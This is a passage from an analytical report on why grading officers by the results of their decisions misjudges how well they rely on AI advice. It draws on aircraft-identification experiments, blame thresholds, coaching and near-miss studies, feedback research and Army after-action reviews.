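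*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also suggests that people find it hard to tell when an AI is right. In an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions alone provided about 65% of the value that perfect use of the available information would have added. People provided about 15% unaided and only 30% when they could see the AI's predictions.

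Guo and colleagues' method needs far more data than a military review is likely to have. Their illustrative study has 200 people making 20 decisions each. When every case is unique, as a hotel review or a battle is, it is also difficult to keep knowledge of the individual results out of the benchmark. If a set of facts occurs only once in the data and the AI was right that time, a simple calculation gives the AI a 100% chance of being right whenever those facts occur. The benchmark's imaginary decision-maker then effectively knows the answers in advance, and real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues used this simple calculation for their main analyses, then grouped similar cases and confirmed that their conclusions still held.

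### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues graded reliance by whether the advice was correct, but only where participants could check it. They compared the 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Everyone had to use the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile.

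After five practice rounds, participants identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

For the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, Kahn and colleagues used four codes. Following wrong advice was "automation bias", and rejecting correct advice was "algorithm aversion". Following correct advice was "correct use", and rejecting wrong advice was "correct reject". These are the codes that reflect an error:

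| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds coded | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages are shares of all coded rounds. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. In those rounds, the cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

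Coding by correctness is defensible in the easier rounds because participants had a guide to the aircraft and could see all three features. Someone who compared the picture with the guide would find the right answer whatever the adviser said. Following wrong advice therefore meant overlooking evidence on the screen, although some participants may have run out of time in the seven seconds they had to look.

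In the harder rounds, one feature was hidden. Suppose the two visible features fit a friendly and a hostile aircraft equally well, and an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a hostile one. Accepting the report is the better choice, yet coding by correctness would label one acceptance in ten as automation bias. It would also credit a participant who rejected the report on a whim and happened to be right. Unlike the enemy's attack in the reserve example, the aircraft's identity was already fixed when the participant chose, but that made no difference to someone who couldn't see it. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of the coding for this reason.

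The figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues say they tested responses to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of coded rounds suggests that they counted nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 such rounds. They coded 516. If the advice was correct in about half of these, the cadets "rejected" correct advice almost nine times in ten. This is hard to believe of people who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, unless many already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from other reasons for not switching.

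The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but it may partly reflect skill at identifying aircraft. Civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart could reasonably follow an adviser described as extensively tested, even though the advice in this experiment was wrong about half the time. The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

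Another result is better evidence of the cadets' strategy because it doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. The cadets seem to have adjusted their reliance to the accuracy they had reason to expect, which is the standard in strategy grading.

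### How often luck decides the grade

In the reserve example, every officer marked down for under-reliance chose well, and all those credited with relying on the AI correctly were lucky.

When the stakes are equal, the rate of misgrading is simply the chance that the less likely event happens. The last column gives the cost of choosing the wrong crossing, measured as the additional expected loss of crossings:

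| Chance of a northern attack | Sound overrides marked wrong | Additional expected loss from leaving the reserve north |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 35% | 35% | 0.30 |
| 45% | 45% | 0.10 |

When the two options are nearly equal, grading by results is little better than chance at identifying the right decision. A commander who wanted only to catch reckless decisions might accept this, since most of those decisions would fail and attract attention. But the grades for close calls go on the same record and count just as much.

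A result can still be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer cannot see the officer's reasons, and many results are better evidence than one. The difficulty is how many it takes. Suppose one officer's choices succeed 65% of the time and another's 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin between the crossings. A commander wants a test that a coin-tosser would pass no more than 5% of the time and that the better officer would pass 80% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in a handbook from the American standards institute, gives the usual formula for such problems, which factories use to decide how many parts to inspect. For these figures, the required number of choices is:

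((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15)² ≈ 67

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% that the commander chose. The 0.15 is the difference between the two success rates. Because successes come in whole numbers, a common correction raises the answer from 67 to about 74. At one contested recommendation a week, even 67 choices would take more than 15 months.

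This test compares one officer's record with a fixed standard of 50%. Comparing two officers with each other would require about 134 choices from each, by the corresponding calculation, because luck affects both records. Forecasting contests have the same difficulty. In a simulation described in *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, standard tests could not reliably distinguish forecasters even when one was consistently off by about ten percentage points.

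Commanders are more likely to have only a handful of choices to judge by. With five choices per officer, the weaker officer will score at least as well as the stronger one about 43% of the time (21% outright wins and 22% ties). With twenty choices each, the weaker officer will still score at least as well about 21% of the time. Picking the best record from a large group makes the problem worse. If ten officers each make five choices by tossing a coin, there is a 27% chance that at least one will get all five right.

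Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the cases are independent and equally difficult. Five decisions in one battle may all depend on the same enemy plan, so an officer who misreads it once may fail five times. Commanders may also give the hardest problems to their best officers. If the best choice succeeds 55% of the time in one sector and 80% in another, an officer who always makes the best choice in the first sector will usually have a worse record than a mediocre officer in the second. More results will not correct this bias unless the reviewer also knows how difficult each case was.

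### When one mistake costs far more than the other

A targeting aid recommends a strike on a building, and the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that civilians are inside. Count a strike on an empty of civilians, valid target as a gain of 1, and let a strike that hits civilians cost 20. The number 20 is only an illustration, and a real strike would also have to satisfy the laws of war. If *q* is the chance that civilians are present, the expected value of striking is:

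(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 20

The expected value is negative whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 10% it is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, an average loss larger than the gain from a successful strike, so refusing is clearly right.

Still, 90% of such refusals will look needless because no civilians were there. If the officer refuses ten similar strikes, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten refusals will look needless. In that case, an officer who approved the same ten strikes would have a perfect record, and a reviewer who grades by results would prefer that officer, whose policy was far worse.

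The refusals will look even worse if nobody investigates the buildings thoroughly. Suppose observers discover civilians only half the time they are present, and reviewers assume a building was empty whenever none are found. Each refusal then has a 5% chance of looking justified, and the chance that all ten look needless rises to about 60%.

When stakes are unequal, more data cannot fix a review that only counts right and wrong decisions. Over a thousand similar cases, the officer who always refuses will be right about 10% of the time and the one who always strikes about 90%. Luck has largely cancelled out by then, but the officer with the worse policy still ranks first. Measuring the value lost, as Guo and colleagues recommend, ranks them correctly on average, because striking has an expected loss of about 1,100 and refusing has none.

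A reviewer who weighs the results still depends on rare events. The reviewer could check the officer's judgment by taking many cases with an estimated 10% risk and seeing whether civilians were present more than 4.8% of the time. By the same formula as before, with the same 5% and 80%, that takes about 133 cases. If carrying out the strikes were the only way to find out, about 13 of them would hit civilians. Surveillance of targets that officers refused to strike could provide the same evidence without that harm, if someone paid for it and kept the records.

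The error can also favor refusal. If the officer puts the risk at 2%, striking has an expected value of 0.58 on the same assumptions, so refusing is the worse choice. Yet if civilians do turn out to be inside, refusing will look wise and striking reckless. A reviewer who knew only the result could not distinguish this refusal from one made when the officer put the risk at 10%.

### When the software changes

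A long record may describe software that the officer no longer uses. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI aid is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the officer is right 61% of the time and should usually override the aid. Then the supplier updates the model and its accuracy rises to 85%. The officer is still right 70% of the time overall, but now in only 29% of disagreements. The officer should now usually accept the aid's answer, even though the record from before the update supports overriding it.

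An update can also make an aid worse at a particular task while improving it elsewhere, and officers who had learned to trust it would then accept bad advice for reasons that were sound before the update. By the same formula, an officer would need about 14 disagreements to establish even a change as large as the one from 61% to 29%. A smaller change would take many more, and the supplier might update the model again before the officer had seen enough.

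The same software can become less reliable when conditions change. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool trained during a dengue outbreak, which may keep diagnosing dengue when colds and influenza are far more common. In their experiment, an AI trained on too many dengue cases made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on it. The participants were lay people, but a planning aid trained on one enemy's habits could similarly mislead a staff facing another.

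Reviewers therefore need to know which version of the software an officer used and what the officer knew at the time about its accuracy. If they pooled equal numbers of disagreements from before and after the update, they would find that the officer had been right in about 45% of them, which is not the rate for either version.

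## How people graded by results change their behaviour

An officer who expects reviewers to grade by results can choose whatever would be easiest to defend if it failed. In the medical experiments, raters tended to judge a failed override more harshly than a failed acceptance. The more a cautious officer expects reviewers to differ in this way, the stronger the pressure to accept AI advice.

### How much blame it takes to change a choice

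Let *q* be the chance, in the officer's estimate, that overriding is right. With only two river crossings, accepting the advice fails whenever overriding would have succeeded. Suppose reviewers ignore successes, give one unit of blame for a failed acceptance and give *B* units for a failed override. The expected blame is then:

- Override: (1 − *q*) × *B*
- Accept: *q* × 1

Overriding carries less expected blame when (1 − *q*) × *B* is smaller than *q*. Adding *q* × *B* to both sides gives *B* < *q* × (1 + *B*), so an officer who only wants to minimize blame overrides when:

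*q* > *B* / (*B* + 1)

| Blame for a failed override, relative to a failed acceptance | The officer overrides when the chance of being right exceeds | Resulting mistakes when the stakes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | Overrides good advice when *q* is 33% to 50% |
| The same | 50% | None |
| 1.5 times as much | 60% | Accepts bad advice when *q* is 50% to 60% |
| 3 times as much | 75% | Accepts bad advice when *q* is 50% to 75% |

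The operations officer in the reserve example puts the chance of a southern attack at 65%. If *B* is 3, sending the reserve south has an expected blame of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, and leaving it in the north has an expected blame of 0.65. An officer who minimizes blame will therefore follow advice they think is probably wrong. Over 100 such decisions, the division would lose about 65 crossings instead of 35.

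Nobody appears to have measured *B* among military reviewers, so the value of 3 is only an illustration. Jurors in the brain-bleed experiment faulted radiologists who contradicted the AI about 1.46 times as often as they faulted those who agreed with it. If *B* were 1.46, the threshold would be 59%, and the operations officer would still override. The officer would switch to accepting once *B* passed 1.86 (0.65 divided by 0.35).

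This is the same figure at which, earlier, a more valuable northern crossing would justify leaving the reserve there. For an officer who minimizes blame, tripling the blame for a failed override has the same effect as tripling the value of the northern crossing. Equal blame is therefore right only when the two mistakes do equal harm. In the targeting example, a strike that hits civilians does 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If blame is proportional to harm, *B* is 1/20 and the officer refuses whenever the chance of civilians exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, which is the correct threshold. If reviewers blamed both mistakes equally, the officer would approve strikes unless civilians were more likely than not to be inside.

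Reviewers never hear about many needless refusals, so an officer can expect less blame for them. If reviewers blamed both mistakes equally but discovered only one needless refusal in ten, *B* would be 0.1 and the threshold about 9%. That is much better than 50% but still almost twice what it should be.

Most officers also care about holding the crossing. Suppose the operations officer minds losing it as much as being blamed for a failed acceptance. With *B* at 3, a failed override counts as 1 + 3 = 4 for this officer and a failed acceptance as 1 + 1 = 2, so the threshold for overriding is 4/6, or 67%. At 65%, the officer still accepts the advice. An officer who minds losing the crossing twice as much as that blame has a threshold of 62.5%, and so overrides the advice and sends the reserve south.

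Credit for success can offset blame for failure. If an officer earned two units of credit for a successful override and none for a successful acceptance, the threshold at *B* = 3 would return to 50%. But commanders may see a successful override as simply part of the officer's job.

When reviewers worry more about rubber-stamping, *B* may fall below 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and the officer thinks the aid is 60% likely to be right. The expected blame is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for overriding and 0.4 for accepting, so the officer rejects good advice to look independent. Over 100 such decisions, the division would lose 60 crossings instead of 40. A campaign against automation bias could have this effect if it punished officers only for accepting bad advice.

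### Defensive medicine

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they make a choice mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties prone to lawsuits. About 93% said they practiced it, typically by ordering extra tests or referring patients to other doctors. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue.

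These doctors were reporting their own motives during a malpractice insurance crisis, and some may have exaggerated to make a point about lawsuits. We also can't tell from the survey how often the defensive choice was worse for the patient. But it suggests that fear of blame can have effects the threshold leaves out, because people can also delay a decision or avoid having to make it. An officer might wait for one more report before contradicting the aid, and an hour's delay could mean losing the crossing, whereas an unnecessary scan mostly costs money.

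### Coaches who change what barely failed

Grading by results can also affect what people conclude from their own decisions. Professional basketball coaches are an unusually good test case because they make similar decisions dozens of times a season and their employers judge them by wins. American teams fired 12 coaches in 2016, and the Phoenix Suns later fired Earl Watson after losing the first three games of a season.

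Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined whether coaches changed their starting line-up after a close game. Teams that lose by one point have played about as well as teams that win by one point, and both win almost the same share of the five games before and after. A coach who responded only to how well the team played would be equally likely to change the line-up after either result.

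Coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, an account by one of the researchers based on more than 20,000 games. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* reports a larger gap, with coaches making changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. Its figures may cover a wider range of close games, whereas the 17% compares losing by one point with winning by one point.

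Free throws, the unopposed shots that follow a foul, are a second test because a coach can hardly affect how many the opponents make. When opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is tiny, but it should be zero. Coaches did not seem to influence the shooting by having their players foul the worst shooters. If they did, some teams would consistently face poor free-throw shooting and betting markets would anticipate it, but neither happened.

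The researchers estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. Narrow winners made the opposite mistake and kept line-ups that needed changing. *Replication* (2023) found the main pattern again in the men's professional league, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

The coaches may have changed their line-ups after defeats to protect their jobs, because an owner might see a coach who changes nothing as passive. The data are consistent with both this explanation and the possibility that coaches misread their losses. Teaching coaches about luck might help if they are misreading the games, but if they are protecting their jobs, only a change in how owners judge them would help.

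An officer who changed methods after every failure would do much worse than the coaches. Suppose the operations officer faces the reserve problem repeatedly. Following the radio reports succeeds 65% of the time and following the aid 35% of the time. The officer repeats whichever method just succeeded and abandons whichever just failed. In the long run, this officer follows the reports in 65% of battles and the aid in 35%, and the overall success rate is:

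0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5%

Sticking with the reports would have succeeded 65% of the time. This example assumes that the reports are better. An officer who doesn't know which source is better has good reason to learn from failures, but should rarely reverse a policy because of a single failure.

### Near misses that look like successes

Success can also mislead people who judge decisions by their results. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped to avert a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and significantly different ratings after a failure.

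In further experiments, participants who learned of earlier near misses before choosing between a safer and a riskier option chose the riskier one more often than those who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer but did not necessarily think failure had become less probable, although learning that earlier missions had survived a hazard could reasonably lower someone's estimate of the danger.

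People take more risks after good luck even when they have nothing to learn from it. In experiments reported in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants guessed coin tosses, then bet on how many of the next five they would guess correctly. The safest bet paid 25 cents whatever happened, and the riskiest paid $8 for five correct guesses. With a fair coin, betting on at least three correct guesses has the highest expected payoff, $1.00, however well someone has guessed so far. In three experiments, people who had guessed well chose riskier bets. Another experiment, with a cruder measure of risk-taking, showed no such effect.

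Expertise may not help much. A 2011 release carried by Newswise reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. However, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) report in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people become less careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more careful when they see it as one that almost did. Real behavior is also less predictable than these experiments might suggest. Dillon describes a study of South Carolina, where people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm struck North Carolina. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

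A poor decision to accept AI advice that turns out well by luck is also a near miss. If the operations officer had ignored the radio reports and the attack had happened to be a northern one, the staff might have paid less attention to such reports in the next battle.

Routine staff work could hide many more near misses. Suppose that one in 20 AI-drafted orders contains a serious error, and that only one in five of those errors causes harm because somebody usually notices in time. Each unchecked order then has a 1% chance of causing harm. A staff that issues 50 orders without checking them has a 61% chance of causing no harm, and may then conclude that checking is unnecessary. But the chance that all 50 orders are free of serious errors is less than 8%, so a staff that went back and counted errors as well as harm would very probably find the problem.

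NASA had similar evidence before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights. Those shuttles returned safely, and Design World describes the flights as near misses that became successes. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

### Trust after the software fails

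Results may also change how much people trust the software. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of 150 pictures. In each of 40 later trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

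When participants' first answer was right and the aid was wrong, their trust in the aid fell by an average of 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and 3.7 points if it was right (*d* = 0.36). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, because the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

However, with only two pictures to choose from, participants given bad advice ended up wrong if they accepted it and right if they overrode it, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the result from that of the choice. Those who gave up a right answer to follow the aid presumably trusted it more, or their own memory less, so their trust may have had further to fall. When the aid was right, trust rose by similar amounts whether the final answer was right (1.9 points) or wrong (1.6).

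If the result affects trust in an aid, a staff that catches the aid's mistakes may still trust it too much. An officer who rejects a bad forecast and holds the crossing has learned as much about the aid's reliability as one who accepts the forecast and loses the crossing. The first officer may still think better of the aid, because the override turned its failure into a near miss.

Despite any such bias, participants' trust broadly rose with the aid's accuracy. Nobody told them how accurate it was, but they saw the result of each choice within moments. After 40 trials, their trust averaged 56.6 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%.

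### Correcting the wrong thing

Learning is harder when people see the result only after a series of decisions. In Parakh and Feigh's *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), 26 video-game players each commanded a naval force with two AI advisers. Once a minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's ship, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Each player completed six games, which lasted up to seven minutes each and ended with a score.

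The timing of the defense affected scores most, and the timing of the attack mattered less. Players did best when they launched defenders late and gradually, whereas the defense adviser favored sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Yet after a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and stopped following the attack adviser's recommendation to attack early, attacking late instead.

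Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defense and therefore held aircraft back from the attack. They inferred this from the players' moves, because the analysis did not include the players' own explanations. They also identified the best strategy from scores in these games and did not prove it optimal. Some games were harder than others, so a bad score did not always mean bad decisions. Players may also have changed tactics partly because the next game looked different. The screen displayed a running score, so feedback came sooner than it would in a military campaign.

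Football coaches seem to make a similar mistake. An earlier version of the coaching study by Lefgren and colleagues found that coaches revised their offensive strategy after a loss even when the defense was to blame. A military headquarters could do the same if it uses one AI agent to summarize intelligence, another to forecast the attack and a third to propose where the reserve should go. If a crossing falls because the summary left out a report, the staff may blame the agent that proposed the placement, because its recommendation is the one they remember acting on. No one has tested this with a military staff.

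### When results help people learn

Hiding results from officers would prevent some of these mistakes, but it might also stop officers from learning when to trust an aid. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they went along.

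People and AI together scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two in studies without such feedback, and 0.12 above it in studies with feedback. The estimated benefit of feedback was 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69), and Berger and colleagues put the probability of a benefit at 84%. The estimate is slightly larger than the gap between the two scores because it comes from a separate summary of the statistical model.

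The evidence that feedback helped was stronger when the AI also explained its advice, with an estimated benefit of 0.60 standard deviations (0 to 0.94) and a 97% probability that there was a benefit. When people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from results whether to believe them. This is an argument for showing staff how a language model's recommendations turned out when the model gives fluent reasons for everything.

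This evidence for feedback is tentative. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only four provided both feedback and explanations. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time. In three datasets that recorded each trial, they also found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

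Learning was also much easier in these studies than in most military operations. Participants typically made about 30 decisions, always in a laboratory or online, and nearly always received feedback after each one. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Identifying aircraft in a simulator or checking AI-drafted orders for wrong unit names can provide many cases with quick, clear answers. But deciding where to place a reserve offers few cases, and each result depends heavily on chance.

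People may overreact to results even when those results are frequent, prompt and unambiguous. Basketball coaches know the score as soon as the game ends, yet they overreact to narrow defeats, even though losing by one point rather than winning by one is almost no evidence about the quality of the line-up. Feedback is more useful when it shows whether the advice was right, as it did in the picture experiment, than when it shows only how a battle ended.

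A trainer could give officers feedback on how often an aid's forecasts came true without marking anyone down for a particular miss. Most of the experiments with feedback were closer to this than to a career review, though some paid participants for good performance. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how officers would learn if each result could also harm their careers.

Fear of blame could also reduce the feedback officers get. Suppose an officer approves a strike that an AI aid recommended, it kills civilians, and the officer then refuses every similar target the aid recommends. If nobody keeps watching those targets, the officer will never find out whether the first failure was typical or rare. The officer may therefore keep underestimating the aid indefinitely, whereas one who overestimates it will keep approving strikes and seeing the results.

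## After-action reviews and where the result enters them

American soldiers get most of their feedback on an exercise in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what a unit planned, what happened, why, and what to change. A staff that trains with an AI aid will probably also discuss its decisions to accept or override the aid's advice there. The Army tells leaders not to use these reviews to judge success or failure, but the participants know how the exercise ended, and that knowledge can affect every stage of the discussion.

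### From umpires to open discussion

Until the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting, the senior umpire announced the outcome and lectured the soldiers on their errors. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) reports that soldiers resented this "performance critique", which depended largely on one person's opinion.

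The Army took part of the after-action review from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist and historian who documented battles in the Second World War. He could not reconstruct them from official records, so he gathered the participants immediately after the fighting and questioned them as a group. By the end of the war, Marshall and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. Army researchers later wanted the same factual, non-punitive atmosphere in training.

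They also needed a more believable way to decide whose shots had hit. In an infantry exercise that the Army introduced in 1973, every rifle had a telescope and every helmet had a number. A soldier fired a blank and reported the number seen through the telescope, and a controller on the other side declared that opponent a casualty. Lasers were later used to record hits. In early trials, soldiers gathered on their own initiative to work out what had happened.

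Better scoring made results credible, but it did not show whether the decisions behind them were sound. A staff that lost a crossing could no longer blame the umpire, but it still had no measurement of how likely the northern attack had looked beforehand. People may even give a result more weight in judging a decision when nobody disputes the result.

### How a review runs

The current rules for after-action reviews are in an appendix to the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0* (2021), its field manual on training. TC 7-0.1 is a more detailed guide to them, according to the Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025). The Army still presented both as current in January 2026, in *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026).

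Before the exercise, the commander decides who will lead the review, when it will take place and what it will cover. The facilitator may come from inside or outside the unit. An outside evaluator should have at least the same rank as the unit's leader, but commanders who have to choose should put experience ahead of rank. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), an older guide, allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion or larger unit. A squad can hold an informal review on the spot, using pinecones to represent its members.

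The facilitator first reviews what was supposed to happen by restating the mission and the training objectives. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force (the soldiers who play the enemy) then explains its plan. Next, the group establishes what happened, with accounts from as many ranks as possible. Participants then discuss what went right and wrong. Finally, they discuss how to perform the task next time and who will make the changes.

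Several rules protect open discussion. The facilitator asks open-ended questions, permits respectful disagreement and avoids telling soldiers what was good or bad. The U.S. Army reminds participants that nobody has all the answers, whatever their rank or "strength of personality". Participants should concentrate on what went wrong, not on who was responsible, and if necessary refer to "the platoon leader" instead of giving a name. Using a job title would do little to hide the identity of the officer in the reserve example, because a division has only one operations officer.

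The 2021 appendix does not tell leaders to judge a choice by what the person knew at the time. The 2013 guide came closer because it included a discussion, missing from the appendix, of the risk assessment the unit had made before the event. That assessment shows what the unit feared before anyone knew the result.

The main safeguard in the Army's after-action review is to emphasize "meeting the Army standard on tasks rather than judging success or failure". This works well for tasks with published steps and measures. A patrol that searches an area correctly and finds nothing has still met the standard. But a commander can hardly use a task standard to determine which crossing the enemy will attack. If the training objective is for the reserve to defeat the main attack, a unit that compares its performance with that objective is still judging by results.

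### Where the result gets in

People misremember their own forecasts once they know the result, which can distort the account of what happened. The operations officer may recall having been less sure of a southern attack than the original 35% estimate implied. *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) advises facilitators to guard against false memories by having team members check one another and by showing recordings of the action. Recordings can show when the reserve left, but not how likely the officer thought a northern attack was.

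Results also influence which moments people discuss. The U.S. Army's 2013 guide offers some protection by having evaluators identify critical events beforehand and position themselves to watch them. For example, before anyone knows whether a crossing will hold, they may decide to observe how the staff places its reserve. After the exercise, though, the facilitator has to select from everyone's notes, and the most dramatic loss is an obvious choice.

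In Morrison and Meliza's account, the review leader moves from the agreed facts to "key outcomes" and then asks why they happened. In their fictional example, a tank platoon reaches its position late and fails to cover a second platoon, which the enemy destroys as it crosses open ground. The company traces the loss to the late arrival and looks for better ways to coordinate fire with movement. The lesson is sensible, but if the enemy had been looking elsewhere, the second platoon would have crossed safely and the company might never have discussed the late arrival.

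Once the group takes up a loss, it has to find the causes, and the opposing commander's testimony is unusually valuable for this. In a war, the staff may never learn why the enemy attacked in the north, but in an exercise the opposing commander can tell them how close the choice was. If the commander almost went south, the staff has direct evidence that its own estimate was reasonable. The testimony can also mislead, because a clear explanation of why the north was attractive gives the group the kind of neat story that Roese and Vohs say makes a result seem inevitable.

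The result can also influence the review when participants decide what to sustain and what to improve. The U.S. Army asks them to consider whether decisions and actions were "ethical, effective, and efficient". A sound decision to override the AI was not effective, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the crossing was lost. *We Train Hard So Why Don't We Always Learn*, an article on the Australian Army forum The Cove, warns against labeling observations "sustain", "fix" or "improve" before discussing them. If someone has already listed the placement of the reserve under "improve", they probably did so because the crossing was lost.

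### The reserve decision reviewed twice

Suppose the reserve example is a training exercise, in which the operations officer overrides the aid and sends the reserve south. Everything is identical until the attack. These two reviews are hypothetical, but each follows the Army's agenda:

| Step in the review | Attack in the south, crossing holds | Attack in the north, crossing falls |
|---|---|---|
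| What was supposed to happen | The reserve would meet the main attack. | The reserve would meet the main attack. |
| What happened | Fresh reports arrived, and the reserve went south and beat the attackers. | The aid advised north, the operations officer overrode it, and the reserve was at the wrong crossing. |
| What went right or wrong | The staff acted quickly on the latest reports. | The staff trusted unconfirmed reports over the aid. |
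| What to do next time | Rely on current reports when they conflict with the aid. | Get the chief of staff's approval before overriding the aid. |

Everything both reviews say about what happened is true. After the success, nobody has much reason to mention the aid's advice, since it would only have led the reserve to the wrong place. After the failure, the review focuses on that advice. The staff learns to override more readily after the success and less readily after the failure, although the officer made the same decision on the same information.

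A better review would produce mostly the same lessons whichever direction the attack came from. The staff could ask why the aid lacked the latest reports and arrange for it to receive them. They could also ask whether the officer had time to confirm the reports, since that affects the quality of the decision. A northern attack would rightly give them more reason to check how reliable the reports were, but it would not show that 35% had been a bad estimate.

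The lesson from a failed exercise may also remain in force after people have forgotten the exercise. In its 2013 guide, the U.S. Army tells leaders to revise a unit's standing procedures if a review reveals problems with them. Suppose a staff adopts the approval rule after its first failed override. If it faces the reserve problem in three independent exercises and makes the sound choice to override each time, there is a 73% chance (1 − 0.65³) that at least one override will fail and trigger the rule. If officers then follow the aid because approval is too hard to get, the chance of success in similar cases drops from 65% to 35%.

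### What trainers do in practice

The reserve reviews are designed for a facilitator who follows the agenda and lets the staff talk. In *After Action Reviews*, Salter and Klein (2007) studied 40 platoon and company reviews at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk to find out how closely trainers keep to the Army's method. They watched reviews in person and on video, compared them with the Army's 1993 guide, and interviewed trainers.

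Some trainers were nearly perfect, but even many of the most proficient gave too much information and turned the discussion into a lecture or critique. Some had prepared slides and seemed to feel obliged to get through all of them, relevant or not. Salter and Klein called their sample very limited and found no other systematic pattern. Some reviews began badly and improved, and others were good in one part and poor in another.

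Trainers at the center received an 80-minute class on reviews, with 74 slides that included warnings against lecturing. Their handbook recommended spending a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it. In a 45-minute platoon review, that leaves about 11 minutes to discuss the causes of everything that comes up. Working out why an officer rejected a forecast could easily take that long by itself.

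A 1987 study by Downs, Johnson and Fallesen, which Salter and Klein cite, suggests that trainers may not ask for an officer's reasons. The study analyzed six videotaped reviews of command groups and counted 1,959 comments by the leaders and 354 questions, or about 15% of the total. Most of the questions were about a specific performance rather than the reasons for it. Participation was greatest where the leader asked the most questions. Another analysis, of platoon and company reviews, found high participation in only a quarter of them.

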